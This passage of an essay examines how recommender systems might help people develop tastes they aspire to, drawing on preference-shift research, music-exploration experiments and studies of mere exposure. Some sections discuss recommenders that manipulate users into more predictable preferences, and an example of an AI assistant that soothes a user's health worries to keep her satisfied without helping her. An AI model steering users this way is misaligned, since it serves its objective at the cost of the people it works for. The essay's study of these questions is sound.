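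They also observe that one can keep the numbers in Bob's example and change the story so that the influence seems welcome, so the mathematics alone may not be enough to determine the right goal for the system. Likewise, if we swapped the labels on the quartets and the game in Jane's table, the system would teach her quartets for the same reason it now teaches her the game.

### Penalising changes in preference

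A designer could measure how far a recommender changes its users and penalise excessive change, instead of shortening the horizon. Carroll and co-authors had proposed this earlier, in *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), which cites Callard's *Aspiration* and Paul's *Transformative Experience*. They train a model on records of past use to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences, so that the designer can check the recommender before releasing it. The designer also defines a "safe policy", a region of recommending behaviour believed to be harmless, and trains the recommender to stay close to it. Carroll and co-authors are especially concerned about changes that make users more predictable. In their simulations, recommenders that stayed within the safe region avoided such manipulation and still produced engagement.

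A longer version, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), compares recommenders with and without the penalty. In one comparison, the recommender without it made recommendations that scored 7.49 by the preferences users had under its influence, −0.08 by the preferences they started with, and −1.09 by the preferences they would have had after random recommendations. With the penalty, the three scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. The penalty reduced engagement somewhat, but the recommendations were acceptable by all three sets of preferences.

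This would protect Bob, but Jane wants her preferences to shift, and a penalty that measures distance from her starting point works against her. A crude version of the test adds each option's total by her current scores to its total by her starting scores. Pop gets 600 + 600 = 1,200, and quartets get 707 + 200 = 907. The game gets 858 + 500 = 1,358 and still ranks first. The quartets fall from second place to last place because Jane started far from liking them, which is also why she needs help.

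The 2021 paper proposes that designers characterise unwanted shifts explicitly, but one person may aspire to a shift that another doesn't want. To count Jane's new taste for quartets as a safe change, the designer would need to know her meta-preferences, as Ashton and Franklin argue.

### Eight answers to whose preferences count

In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose rewards a system should maximise. They propose two of these themselves, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each objective to Jane's hundred sessions, assuming that without the service she would keep playing pop and her scores would not change.

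| Objective | Whose scores count | What it plays for Jane |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at the time of each session | The game |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to every session | The game |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start, applied to every session | Pop |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the service | Pop |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at the time, but the service may not alter how they develop | Pop |
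| Myopic reward | Hers in the present session, with no thought for later ones | Pop |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than having no service | Pop |

None of the eight models recommends quartets to Jane unless someone has decided beforehand that a music lover's scores are the correct ones. Two change her preferences in whichever direction produces the highest score, and five leave them unchanged.

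The final reward seems to suit an aspirant, since Callard also judges Jane's efforts by the standards of the person she becomes. But Jane is trying to meet the standards of a particular later self, whereas a system that maximises final reward can produce whichever later self will be easiest to please. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits, so Alice ends up eating badly and truly satisfied.

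Initial reward has the opposite fault, because a system that serves only Jane's starting scores would entrench them. It can also push people towards lives they will dislike. The paper's example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant motivates him, he becomes a poet and finds that he hates it. Judged by his initial preferences, the assistant should still encourage him. Callard's years in classics show that an aspirant may need to stop, and a system that fixed its goal on the day she enrolled could not detect that.

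Natural shifts reward does better if Jane is already changing. Suppose the class alone would raise her score for quartets by 0.2 a session, the rate in the table. The system would then play pop until that score passed 6, and play quartets from the twenty-second session on. It would follow her progress but not add to it. Carroll and colleagues call this the objective's main weakness, because a system that uses it does not help people improve more than they would have on their own.

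ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") allows influence only if every version of the user would welcome it or at least not mind it. This effectively gives a veto to the Jane who is just starting, who rates a session of quartets at 2 and one of pop at 6. Her veto rules out the early sessions on which everything else depends. She could waive it, and by enrolling in the class she more or less has. But she did so by thinking about the scores and deciding to put up with them, and the model cannot represent that decision.

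Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks influencing people in ways they don't want or is too cautious to be much use, and that there may be no definitive standard of what is optimal for someone whose preferences change. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without such a standard. For example, a good music teacher can help a student without a formula for weighing the student's preferences in September against those in June.

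### Short tests and slow tastes

All of this assumes that the designer knows how Jane's tastes will develop, but in practice the service would have to learn this by trying things out. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight, who studies marketing at the University of Toronto, describes a model he published in 2026 of what happens when these trials are too short. Economists had already proposed that listening builds up a stock of experience, which makes later listening more enjoyable. Knight adds that too much listening makes people tire of a style, so enjoyment rises with familiarity, peaks and then falls.

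Engagement therefore reflects both how good a piece is and how familiar its style is. Someone may skip a song because it is bad or because she hasn't yet heard enough like it. Knight considers two kinds of curator who get this wrong. The first understands familiarity perfectly but judges results over too short a period. Platforms usually run tests for weeks or months, but people take years to form a taste for a genre.

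This can happen with Jane's numbers. If she listens three times a week, a 13-week test covers thirty-nine sessions. Quartets would earn 219 points and pop 234, so pop would win the test. Yet in the last nine sessions Jane would have scored quartets at 8, well above pop.

The second curator treats engagement as a sign of fixed quality and doesn't account for how its own earlier recommendations made some styles familiar and others stale. Its predictions can become very accurate because its recommendations keep creating the conditions in which they hold. According to *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026), its rate of trying new things eventually falls to zero. It may alternate between a good item that it has played until listeners tired of it and a poor item that it plays just often enough to confirm that it is poor. It never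 learns that listeners would enjoy the good item again after a break.

In Knight's model, a less accurate recommender can serve listeners better in the long run, because its mistakes expose them to unfamiliar styles and give them a break from their favourites. Welfare rises with the error rate up to a point, then falls because the recommendations become uninformative. Dolan reports that Knight checked his proofs with 1,000 simulated trials and that the study had no human participants, since following tastes over decades isn't practical.

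Accidents would help Jane less than this suggests. Suppose the one-step system usually plays pop but occasionally picks something else by mistake. Quartets overtake pop only after twenty-one accidental plays, while the game needs six. Errors can expose her to anything unfamiliar, and the things she can come to like fastest benefit first. If Jane asked the system to favour chamber music when it departs from pop, the odds would improve, but those plays would then be largely deliberate.

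Knight's main illustration is hip-hop, which many radio stations avoided for years. He thinks a modern recommender would have tested it on fans of disco and funk, found low engagement and dropped it. This is a thought experiment, but hip-hop spread anyway, which is evidence that people can form a taste without much help from the main channels of their time. Jane likewise has influences besides the recommender, including a class and a friend who goes to the symphony. A recommender that controlled everything she heard would do her both more harm and more good than one she used for an hour in the evening.

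The conclusions also depend on the rule by which tastes change, which differs widely between models. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) studies software that assumes fixed preferences while its users are drawn towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions the software still learns what the population wants. But the more it relies on what has already worked, and the less it explores, the more it can polarise its users. The paper also reviews a model by Dean and Morgenstern in which people move towards recommendations that agree with their present views and reject those that don't. Under that rule, a difficult quartet might lower Jane's score from 2 to 1.8, and she could end the hundred sessions liking quartets less than before.

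Di Matteo and Sacco (2026), in *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, likewise treat musical taste as a learning process that changes with each encounter. They argue that existing economic models can't explain how exposure, other people's influence, institutions and algorithms together shape what listeners come to prefer. The example uses a single figure, 0.2 a session, for all of these influences and for any effort Jane makes, so the figure is the same whether she listens closely or while doing something else.

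### Giving weight to past and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew models the person choosing rather than the software. He proposes that she score each option by averaging the scores that her past, present and future selves give it, weighted by how much each self counts.

Suppose that Jane now scores quartets at 3 and pop at 6, and that after a year of listening she would score quartets at 8 and pop at 4. Leave the past aside for the moment, and let w be the weight of her later self, so that her present self has 1 − w. Then:

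Quartets = 3(1 − w) + 8w = 3 + 5w

Pop = 6(1 − w) + 4w = 6 − 2w

Quartets score higher when 3 + 5w is greater than 6 − 2w, that is, when w is more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Jane can therefore prefer quartets even while giving her present self the larger share of the weight. The proposal falls between the one-step system, which in effect sets w to zero, and the final-reward system, which sets it to one.

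Her past preferences matter too. Suppose that two years ago she scored quartets at 1 and pop at 7. If that earlier self gets a fifth of the weight, the later self needs a little over 51 per cent. People often feel they owe something to earlier commitments, which is a reason to count a self who no longer exists, though doing so may seem odd. An aspirant, however, is mostly trying to leave her past behind.

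Jane would come to score pop at 4 only if she spent the year on quartets. If she spent it on pop, her later self would presumably still give pop a 6. If we score each option using the later self it would produce, pop gets 6 whatever the weights, and quartets score higher only when w is above 60 per cent, rather than 43 per cent. The theory therefore needs a rule for which future selves count.

Adding the game exposes a bigger problem. Jane's present self rates it 5 and the self it would produce rates it 9, so its score is 5 + 4w, which is higher than 3 + 5w for every possible weight. Changing the weight changes only how much the future counts, so the model can't take into account that Jane wants one of these futures and never considered the other.

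The system would now choose quartets if it also had a record of Jane's meta-preference. If it counts a gain in enjoyment over the hundred sessions only when she asked for that change, the game stays at its starting score of 5 and totals 500, pop totals 600, and quartets total 707. This rule is crude. It would ignore any welcome change she hadn't asked for, and it couldn't tell whether her score had risen because she had learned to follow the music or because she had grown used to the sound.

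### Who sets the weight

Jane seems the obvious person to choose w, since it is her life, but her behaviour doesn't reveal what she would choose. She acted as though w were above 3/7 when she enrolled in the class, and as though it were below 3/7 when she switched to the comedy on Wednesday. The service could ask her, but if Callard is right, she would be choosing a weight for later scores that she can't supply.

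If the service sets w, the weight given to her later self, it can justify almost any recommendation. With a high w, it could teach her the game and say she will be glad of it later. With a low w, it could keep playing her pop and say it respects her tastes. The choice would belong to a company that profits from her attention. The company could also make it without noticing, since engineers who set how far ahead the software plans are in effect deciding how much her later self should count.

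Jane's later self would be better informed, but she could be consulted only after the listening was over. She would also be judging in her own favour, as would a Jane who had spent the year on the game.

It seems more promising to divide the work between Jane and a teacher who knows both her and quartets. The teacher could estimate the 8, or say that it looks more like a 5. Jane could then decide how much dullness she would accept now in return, which is something she does know about. They would need to revise both figures during the year. With a forecast of 8, Jane prefers quartets only if she gives her later self at least 43 per cent of the weight. If the teacher lowered the forecast to 5 in December and the other scores stayed the same, she would have to give her later self more than 75 per cent.

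## Experiments on recommending what people wish to like

Jane's scores in the models were invented, but experiments with real people give some idea of what happens when software recommends what its users wish they wanted. Psychologists have also spent decades studying why people come to like unfamiliar things and why they give up on them.

### News articles people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each post, people marked on a slider how likely they were to read the article now and how likely they were to save it for later. They also answered two questions on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?"

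The team then trained random forests, models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. For each of ten articles, one model predicted how much a person would actually want to read it, and another predicted how much they would ideally want to. Both used only the person's "now" and "later" answers about the other 42 posts. The software could estimate a newcomer's ideal preferences without asking about them because it had learned from other people which ideals tend to go with which answers. The article it ranked highest was among the person's own top three of the ten at least 55 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a random pick.

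The team preregistered the main experiment, recording its predictions and analysis plan before collecting data from 6,488 new participants. Each participant rated the 42 posts and got one recommendation from the other ten articles. A random draw determined whether this was the article the software predicted she would actually want most, the one it predicted she would ideally want most, or any of the ten. She could accept it or ask for a random article instead, but everyone ended up reading the recommended one. Otherwise, only people who found an article appealing would have reported on it.

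Both kinds of personal recommendation did better than the random one on every measure. The two personal recommendations were often the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they would have differed. Recommendations based on ideal preferences were more likely to offer tips on personal finance, while those based on actual preferences were more likely to feature a paternity scandal.

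| Measure | Article for actual preference | Article for ideal preference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% | – |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Liked it | 4.12 | 3.77 | −0.18 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 |
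| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |

All answers except the choice and the payment are on a 7-point scale. The last column is approximate, calculated from the published test statistics and the number of people. A standard deviation measures how much answers vary from person to person. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small and 0.5 is medium.

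People who got the article for their ideal preference were less likely to choose it and enjoyed it less, but they felt better off for having read it. Khambatta and colleagues had predicted this pattern, and ten of their eleven predictions held. The benefits were modest. Even with ideal recommendations, the average rating for feeling better off was 3.91, just below the midpoint of the scale. The payments were hypothetical, and in a pilot study almost half the participants said they would pay nothing.

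The team also picked the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal preferences, so an ordinary feed might show smaller effects. However, Khambatta and colleagues expect technology companies to see larger effects because their data would allow better predictions.

### What a single session can't show

Someone who would ideally read personal finance tips presumably cares about her savings already. Like the man at the gym, she wants help with something she values. Such help is useful and many people would like it, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone came to care about something new.

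The question about ideals also could not distinguish Jane from Brad, who might give a quartet the same high rating in the week before his exam. The software would treat them alike, basing its guesses about both on other people's ideals.

Timing matters even more, because participants judged the benefit immediately after seeing the articles, by the standards they already had. They were to assume each article would take about two minutes to read. If Jane listened to ten minutes of a quartet, she might also say that it was good for her and rather dull. We would expect lower enjoyment at the start of an aspiration. She needs to know whether the tenth quartet will be less dull than the first, and one session can't show that.

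Some participants said they would rather not read the recommended article but then had to read it. Among them, those given an article for their ideal preference rated themselves 0.27 points more likely than the others, on the 7-point scale, to read similar articles in future. There was no such difference among people who had chosen their article. Perhaps getting past one's own reluctance makes the next attempt easier. But the contrast between those who had been reluctant and those who had chosen was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.050), the researchers had not predicted it, and what people say they will read is weak evidence of what they will read.

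### Six weeks with a new genre

Yu Liang and Martijn Willemsen came closer to Jane's situation by asking people to choose a kind of music that they didn't already listen to. In *Personalized recommendations for music genre exploration* (2019), they compared three lists for starting on the new genre: its most typical tracks, the tracks in it closest to the person's existing taste, and a mixture of the two. The mixed lists came out as more accurate and more representative of the genre than the purely personal ones. People found a list more helpful the more accurate and representative they thought it was.

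A later experiment tested nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options. People chose more distant genres when the most distant ones were listed first, though this had less effect on those more involved with music. The experiment lasted only one session, and participants judged their playlists without listening to them. A companion paper, *Interactive Music Genre Exploration with Visualization and Mood Control*, focused on making the tool easier to understand and control.

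Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, then followed people for six weeks. They recruited regular Spotify listeners, paid them £1 for each of four short sessions, and asked them to choose, from thirteen genres, one they were curious about and wanted to know better. The most distant genres again appeared at the top. People chose classical most often.

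The software gave each track in the genre a score:

Score = w × (match with the listener's taste) + (1 − w) × (match with the genre's typical tracks)

It judged these matches by the energy, danceability, acousticness and valence (roughly, how cheerful a track sounds) that Spotify lists for every track. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quartet's arrangement of a pop song matches Jane's taste at 0.9 and typical classical music at 0.3, while a Haydn quartet matches them at 0.2 and 0.9. The arrangement scores higher when w is 0.8 (0.78 to 0.34), and the Haydn scores higher when w is 0.2 (0.76 to 0.42).

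Each participant started with w set at random to 0.2 or 0.8. In the later sessions they could move w with a slider before getting the next playlist, and some could also see where their earlier playlists had stood. 338 people completed at least two sessions, and 251 completed all four.

People who had picked a distant genre found the playlist of typical tracks more helpful and more satisfying than the personal one. For genres close to their own taste, the choice of playlist made little difference. Starting with typical tracks also led people to ask for slightly less personal playlists in the second session, but this effect faded afterwards. Showing people their previous positions had hardly any effect on how far they explored.

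The share of people who said they had played the playlist at least twice fell over the weeks, from 86 per cent after the first session to 55 per cent after the third. Participants rated the later playlists as more personal and more helpful, but were no more satisfied with them.

Liang and Willemsen also compared people's most-played tracks on Spotify at the beginning and end of the study. The average distance between these tracks and the chosen genre shrank by 0.034. Distances ranged from roughly 0 to 1, so a person who started at 0.5 would have moved about 7 per cent of the way to the genre. The shift was bigger for people who had started with typical tracks, and smaller for people who used Spotify every day and so probably played more other music.

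This is some evidence that people's listening changed, but it is hard to tell why. Listening to the playlist was part of the task, and plays counted towards a person's top tracks even if she listened only for the £1 payment. There was no comparison group without the tool, and Liang and Willemsen acknowledge that outside influences could explain the change. People had also just picked a genre far from their recent listening, and since listening varies from month to month, some of them would probably have drifted closer to it anyway. The researchers took their last measurements at the fourth session, so the study can't show whether the change lasted.

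### Gradual steps, daily tracks and introductions

In *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*, Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025) tried leading beginners to a genre's typical tracks in small steps, since starting with those tracks might put them off. Their software links each song to the ten most similar ones, then finds paths through this network from songs a person already enjoys to songs at the centre of the genre she wants to explore.

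The software has no information at first about which path will suit Jane, so it starts with the same estimate of each path's appeal and updates it as she presses "like" or "dislike". Each estimate is a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, which both start at 1. Its average is a/(a + b), so it starts at 0.5. A first like adds 1 to a, which raises the average to 2/3, and a first dislike adds 1 to b, which lowers it to 1/3. Each rating also changes the estimates for other paths, in proportion to how similar their songs are to the one she rated. If she likes a song and another path has one that is half as similar as a perfect match, that path's a rises by 0.5 and its average rises to 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. So if Jane likes a film score on the way to string quartets, the software will offer her more paths that pass through film scores.

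Participants named 20 songs they enjoyed and a genre to explore, then heard 120 songs in six steps within a fortnight. One group heard songs from the new genre from the start. Another moved towards it gradually along random paths, and a third moved gradually along paths that adapted to its feedback. At the end, those who moved gradually rated their affinity for the genre at 4.87 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.94 for those who started in the genre. The gradual groups also liked 34 per cent of the target-genre songs they received, compared with 12 per cent for the group that started there. Adapting to feedback seemed to help a little more, but that difference was not statistically significant.

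These differences are large, but they come from 21 people. Only six had started straight in the genre, and the participants included staff of the music video company that supplied the data. Another nine people started the experiment but didn't finish, and the music may have put them off. There was also no control group that got recommendations without being led toward any particular genre. The total likes, 45 against 14, mean less than they appear to, because people on a gradual path spend the early steps listening to songs close to the ones they already enjoy.

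The result also seems to conflict with the 2022 study, in which people exploring a distant genre preferred typical tracks. That study had many more participants, but it measured how helpful and satisfying a playlist seemed after a week. Perhaps someone who asks for classical music and gets pop arrangements feels disappointed, while someone who hears 120 classical tracks in a fortnight feels overwhelmed. The experiments don't settle this, and a teacher would probably use both typical tracks and ones closer to the listener's current taste.

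A longer experiment sent daily recommendations of electronic music for twelve weeks to 110 people in southern Europe who had not particularly known or liked the genre. According to *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), varied recommendations made them more open to listening to it. But the researchers had chosen the genre, so the participants were not pursuing a wish of their own. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) points out that researchers who study exploration seldom consider what listeners say they want to discover.

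*Let Me Introduce You* (2026) reports a user study of short introductions to songs outside people's usual taste. Feeling absorbed in a story was the strongest predictor of interest in the song. Learning about the artist or the music's social setting had a weaker effect but was easier to bring about. Both findings fit Wolfson's example of the curious student who reads a critic and wants to hear what the critic heard. The study concerns only the spark of interest, which might be the start of an aspiration.

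### Seeing a painting again

Many of these experiments rest on the hope that people will come to like what they hear often enough. Psychologists call this the "mere exposure" effect because people need only encounter the thing. In the best-known test with art, the psychologist James Cutting (2003) counted how often Impressionist paintings appeared in books and showed students pairs of similar paintings by the same artist. The students preferred the more frequently reproduced painting 59 per cent of the time, though they claimed to recognise fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures.

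The students' preference for the more reproduced paintings did not depend on whether they had studied art history or visited museums. Lecturers and graduate students showed about the same preference, at 57 per cent. But when 63 children aged six to nine judged some of the pairs, they chose the more reproduced painting only 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. If those paintings were simply better to look at, the children might have preferred them too. Cutting concluded that the difference came from the adults' years of casual exposure.

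He also tested the idea in his classroom, briefly showing students the lesser-known paintings four times as often as the famous ones. These students later chose the lesser-known works more often than students who had not seen them in class.

All of Cutting's paintings were by admired artists, though. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) repeated the procedure with paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Pre-Raphaelite, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose glowing cottages one critic called a crime against aesthetics. After repeated exposure, people liked Kinkade's paintings less, but this did not happen with Millais's. Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of exposure depends on the quality of the art. If they are right, Jane could treat repetition as a test, and a quartet she likes less each time she hears it may not deserve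 the effort.

In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting replies that one bad painter can't represent all bad art, and that a fair comparison would need at least two bad artists and two good ones, all from the same period. He accepts that exposure might work differently for bad art. He says he never denied that quality matters and claimed only that he had no way to measure it.

Meskin and colleagues also report an episode that counts against their test. While looking for bad paintings for a follow-up, they considered the work of Armen Eloyan, but they came to like it, decided it couldn't be bad after all, and left it out. If researchers exclude every bad painting that people come to like, their results will inevitably show that people don't come to like bad paintings.

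Other evidence suggests that repetition alone is not enough to make people like something. In *Mere Exposure Makes Negative Pictures Less Likeable* (Pestonji-Dixon and Graf, 2018), 115 people were shown unpleasant pictures too briefly to notice them, and later found those pictures more repulsive. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* reviews earlier research and reports that the exposure effect is somewhat weaker for paintings than for other images, and that too much exposure brings boredom, probably sooner with simple things. Something similar happens with songs, and *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), by researchers at the streaming service Deezer, reports that the size of the effect depends on both the music and the listener.

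Whether people come to like a work of art seems to depend a good deal on what they do while they look at it. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, a paper from 2015, viewers with little experience of art came to like difficult portraits more when they evaluated them repeatedly, but not when they merely became familiar with them. Familiarity was enough for viewers who knew more about art, perhaps because they were already evaluating the portraits without being asked. In the 2023 experiments reported in *Cognitive and affective reflection increases appreciation for less preferred subcategories*, researchers trained people to reflect on kinds of painting they didn't much care for. Afterwards, people liked such paintings more, were more inclined to look at others like them, and spent longer doing so. The researchers found that exposure alone didn't explain this, so Jane has a reason to listen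 closely to quartets rather than have them on while she cooks.

People can also come to like something more without understanding it any better. In *Taste in Art*, Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring (2017) asked people to rate artworks before and after a lecture. A lecture on art history raised the ratings of all the art. A lecture that showed stained slices of body tissue under a microscope, and taught nothing about painting, also raised ratings, but only of some abstract paintings. If a recommender raised Jane's ratings of quartets in the same way, its designers would see a success, but she would be no closer to hearing what music lovers hear.

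### Whether interests are found or made

*Implicit Theories of Interest* (2018), by the psychologists Paul O'Keefe, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton, examines whether people's beliefs about how interests arise affect how they respond when something gets hard. Some people hold what the paper calls a fixed theory, that a person's interests are already there and only need to be found. Others hold a growth theory, that interests develop.

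O'Keefe and his co-authors ran five studies. Students with a fixed theory showed less interest in articles outside the field they already identified with, such as a science student reading about the arts. People with a fixed theory were also more likely to expect that once they found their passion, it would supply endless motivation. In the last study, the researchers used a short text to persuade participants of one theory or the other. The participants then watched an engaging video about black holes, which fascinated most of them, and read a difficult scientific article on the same subject. Interest tended to fall in both groups after the article, but it fell more among those persuaded of the fixed theory.

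This is the closest these experiments come to Jane giving up on a quartet. Under a fixed theory, her boredom would show that music is not for her, whereas under a growth theory it would show only that she has reached the difficult part. A recommender that stops offering quartets after a few skips acts as if the fixed theory were true.

However, the study followed people's interest for only minutes, and the belief came from a text they had just read. Callard's years in classics also show that it would be a mistake to tell Jane that any interest can grow if she persists.

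### The chocolate

Many psychologists would worry about Jane's chocolate, because rewarding people for something can reduce their interest in it. In a typical experiment, a researcher pays some people to do an enjoyable puzzle and asks others to do it without pay. She then leaves them alone with the puzzle and measures how long they keep doing it when there is no more money to earn.

Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled the results of 128 such experiments in a 1999 meta-analysis. Rewards for taking part in an activity reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by 0.40 of a standard deviation. The reduction was 0.36 for rewards for completing a task and 0.28 for rewards for doing it well. Praise increased the time by 0.33. They argue that a reward can feel like control, so people come to see themselves as working for the reward, while people learn from praise that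 they are doing well.

Judy Cameron and David Pierce, whose 1994 meta-analysis had reached much milder conclusions, disagreed. In 2001 they and Katherine Banko published another, *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation: The Myth Continues*. They found harm mainly when the task was already interesting and people were promised a material reward that had little to do with how well they did. For dull tasks, rewards increased the time people later chose to spend on them.

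The two sides are fairly close on the point that matters most for Jane. Deci and his co-authors also held that rewards do little damage to interest in dull tasks, since there is hardly any to lose. The chocolate should be fairly safe early in the course, when she has to pinch herself to stay awake. It becomes riskier as she starts to enjoy herself, so she shouldn't wait too long to give it up.

The comparison is loose, because in the experiments somebody else decides on the reward. Jane gives herself the chocolate for her own purpose, so it may not feel like control. Closer parallels would be a streaming service that gave her a badge for each symphony she finished, for the rewards, and a teacher who told her truthfully that she was hearing more than she did in September, for the praise.

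### How to measure valuing

These experiments measure almost only liking, through ratings, likes, plays, or viewing time. Liking is only part of valuing as Callard defines it. People may like a song because every shop played it last summer and not value it at all. They may also value something for a while before they enjoy it much, and a short study would record that as a failure.

A better experiment would recruit people who say they want to learn to love a genre they don't yet enjoy, and ask them why. Their answers would help distinguish people like Jane from people like Brad or the man at the gym. The experiment would then randomly assign participants to one of four conditions for about a year: their usual recommender, one that aims at their ideal preferences, one that moves gradually and adapts to feedback, or a teacher who talks with them and picks the pieces. In every condition, participants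 would also hear a second, randomly chosen genre equally often. If their liking for it rose as much as their liking for the genre they wanted to love, exposure would probably be the explanation.

The important measurements would come after the tool, the teacher and the payments had gone. Six months later, the researchers could offer each participant a choice between a concert ticket and its price in cash, and see who had sought out music without prompting. They could also play each participant two performances of a piece that nobody had recommended to her and ask how they differed. An experienced listener who didn't know which group she was in could judge her answer. Finally, they could ask whether she would mind losing her interest in quartets, and whether she thought the year had been worth it. The last question is not enough, because people who had learned to love a game instead might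 also say yes.

The study would have to be large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent level, each group needs about 15.7/d² people. That is about 115 for a difference of 0.37, the largest in the news experiment, and about 390 for 0.2, the size of the gain in time well spent. If only 70 per cent finish, as in the gradual discovery study, ending with 390 per group would mean starting with roughly 560, or some 2,240 people across the four conditions. That is a lot for a year-long experiment with teachers, though fewer than Khambatta and colleagues recruited for one sitting.

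Researchers should also follow up the people who leave. Counting only those who finish would make the method that drives away the most beginners look better than it is. Some people will stop because they have given quartets an honest try and found they don't like them, and that shouldn't count as failure. The teacher could record whether she thinks each person in her group who gives up did so too soon.

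## Field data on queues and on feeds that take instructions

A year-long experiment like that would be expensive, but ordinary services already keep some relevant records. Companies that rented DVDs by post had unusually good ones, because customers chose films days or weeks before watching them. The rentals show what a customer hoped to watch, and the order in which she returned the discs shows roughly what she watched first.

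### Films that waited

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian film rental company, between March and June 2006. Customers paid a flat monthly fee to have three films at home at a time, and could keep them as long as they liked without a late fee. They also kept a queue, an ordered list of films they wanted. When a customer returned a disc, Quickflix posted the next available film on the list.

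The researchers expected people to put off watching films with long-term benefits. They called a film a "should" to the extent that it offered such benefits and a "want" to the extent that it offered immediate ones. They had 145 American volunteers rate films from 1 to 7 on each scale, then subtracted the want score from the should score. Only 500 of the rated films were in Quickflix's catalogue, so the researchers used a regression to estimate scores for all 17,258 titles from their genre, age and other features. Being a documentary added nearly two points, and being a comedy subtracted 0.8. The highest-scoring film was *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning documentary from 1942 about the war in Papua New Guinea. The lowest-scoring was *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film.

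Customers kept the worthier films slightly longer. They held a disc for 12 days on average, and the same customer held a film about 2 per cent longer for each standard deviation increase in its score. At the extremes of the score, a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than the action film *Alien vs. Predator*.

People also changed their minds about the order of their films. Milkman and her co-authors looked at 11,964 pairs of films in which the second disc had probably arrived before the first went back. Customers returned the second film first in 13.3 per cent of pairs where the first was the worthier, and in 11.3 per cent of pairs where the second was.

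Milkman and colleagues attribute this to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate pleasure when making a choice. They also surveyed 121 people who had rented a should film before a want film but returned it afterwards. About 65 per cent said the want film had simply been more appealing at the time, and 31 per cent said they were saving the should film until they were in the mood for it. As customers gained experience of renting, the extra time they kept should films shrank, and they didn't switch to less worthy films. The researchers infer that people were learning to stop procrastinating, though experience might also have taught them which should films they would enjoy.

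The scores describe films rather than customers, which matters more for an aspirant. A military historian might have really wanted to see *Kokoda Frontline*. Including such people probably makes the gap look smaller than it was for customers who thought the film would be good for them.

### What an unwatched film can mean

Suppose Jane put a filmed opera on her streaming watchlist in September and hasn't opened it since. Software that learned only from plays and skips would have no more evidence of her interest in the opera than if she had never heard of it. But her watchlist records that she once wanted to watch it later. This is close to the ideal preference that Khambatta and colleagues asked people to report, except that Jane volunteered it.

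The list doesn't show why she hasn't watched the opera. She may have dropped the class in November, given up the aspiration and forgotten to update the list. She may never have had much of an aspiration, and added the opera because her friends were talking about it or out of the guilt that drives Wolfson's second student. Or she may just be waiting for a free evening, like the person who rented *Lawrence of Arabia*.

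The Quickflix data suggest that delay is common, since customers returned 90 per cent of films between 4 and 32 days after renting them. But a return doesn't prove that anyone watched the film. The study also covers only films that Quickflix sent out. A customer who kept moving an opera down her queue would never have received it, so many lapsed and false aspirations would be missing from the data.

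A streaming watchlist is weaker evidence than a rented disc kept at home. The disc took up one of the customer's three places, so keeping it meant going without another film, whereas Jane can leave fifty operas on her list without giving anything up. The service could occasionally ask whether she still wanted them. Removing one would probably mean the wish to watch it had lapsed, but keeping it could mean either that she was waiting for a free evening or that she still liked to think of herself as someone who watches opera.

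### Tweets that people say they want

Services can also ask people about items they have just seen. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

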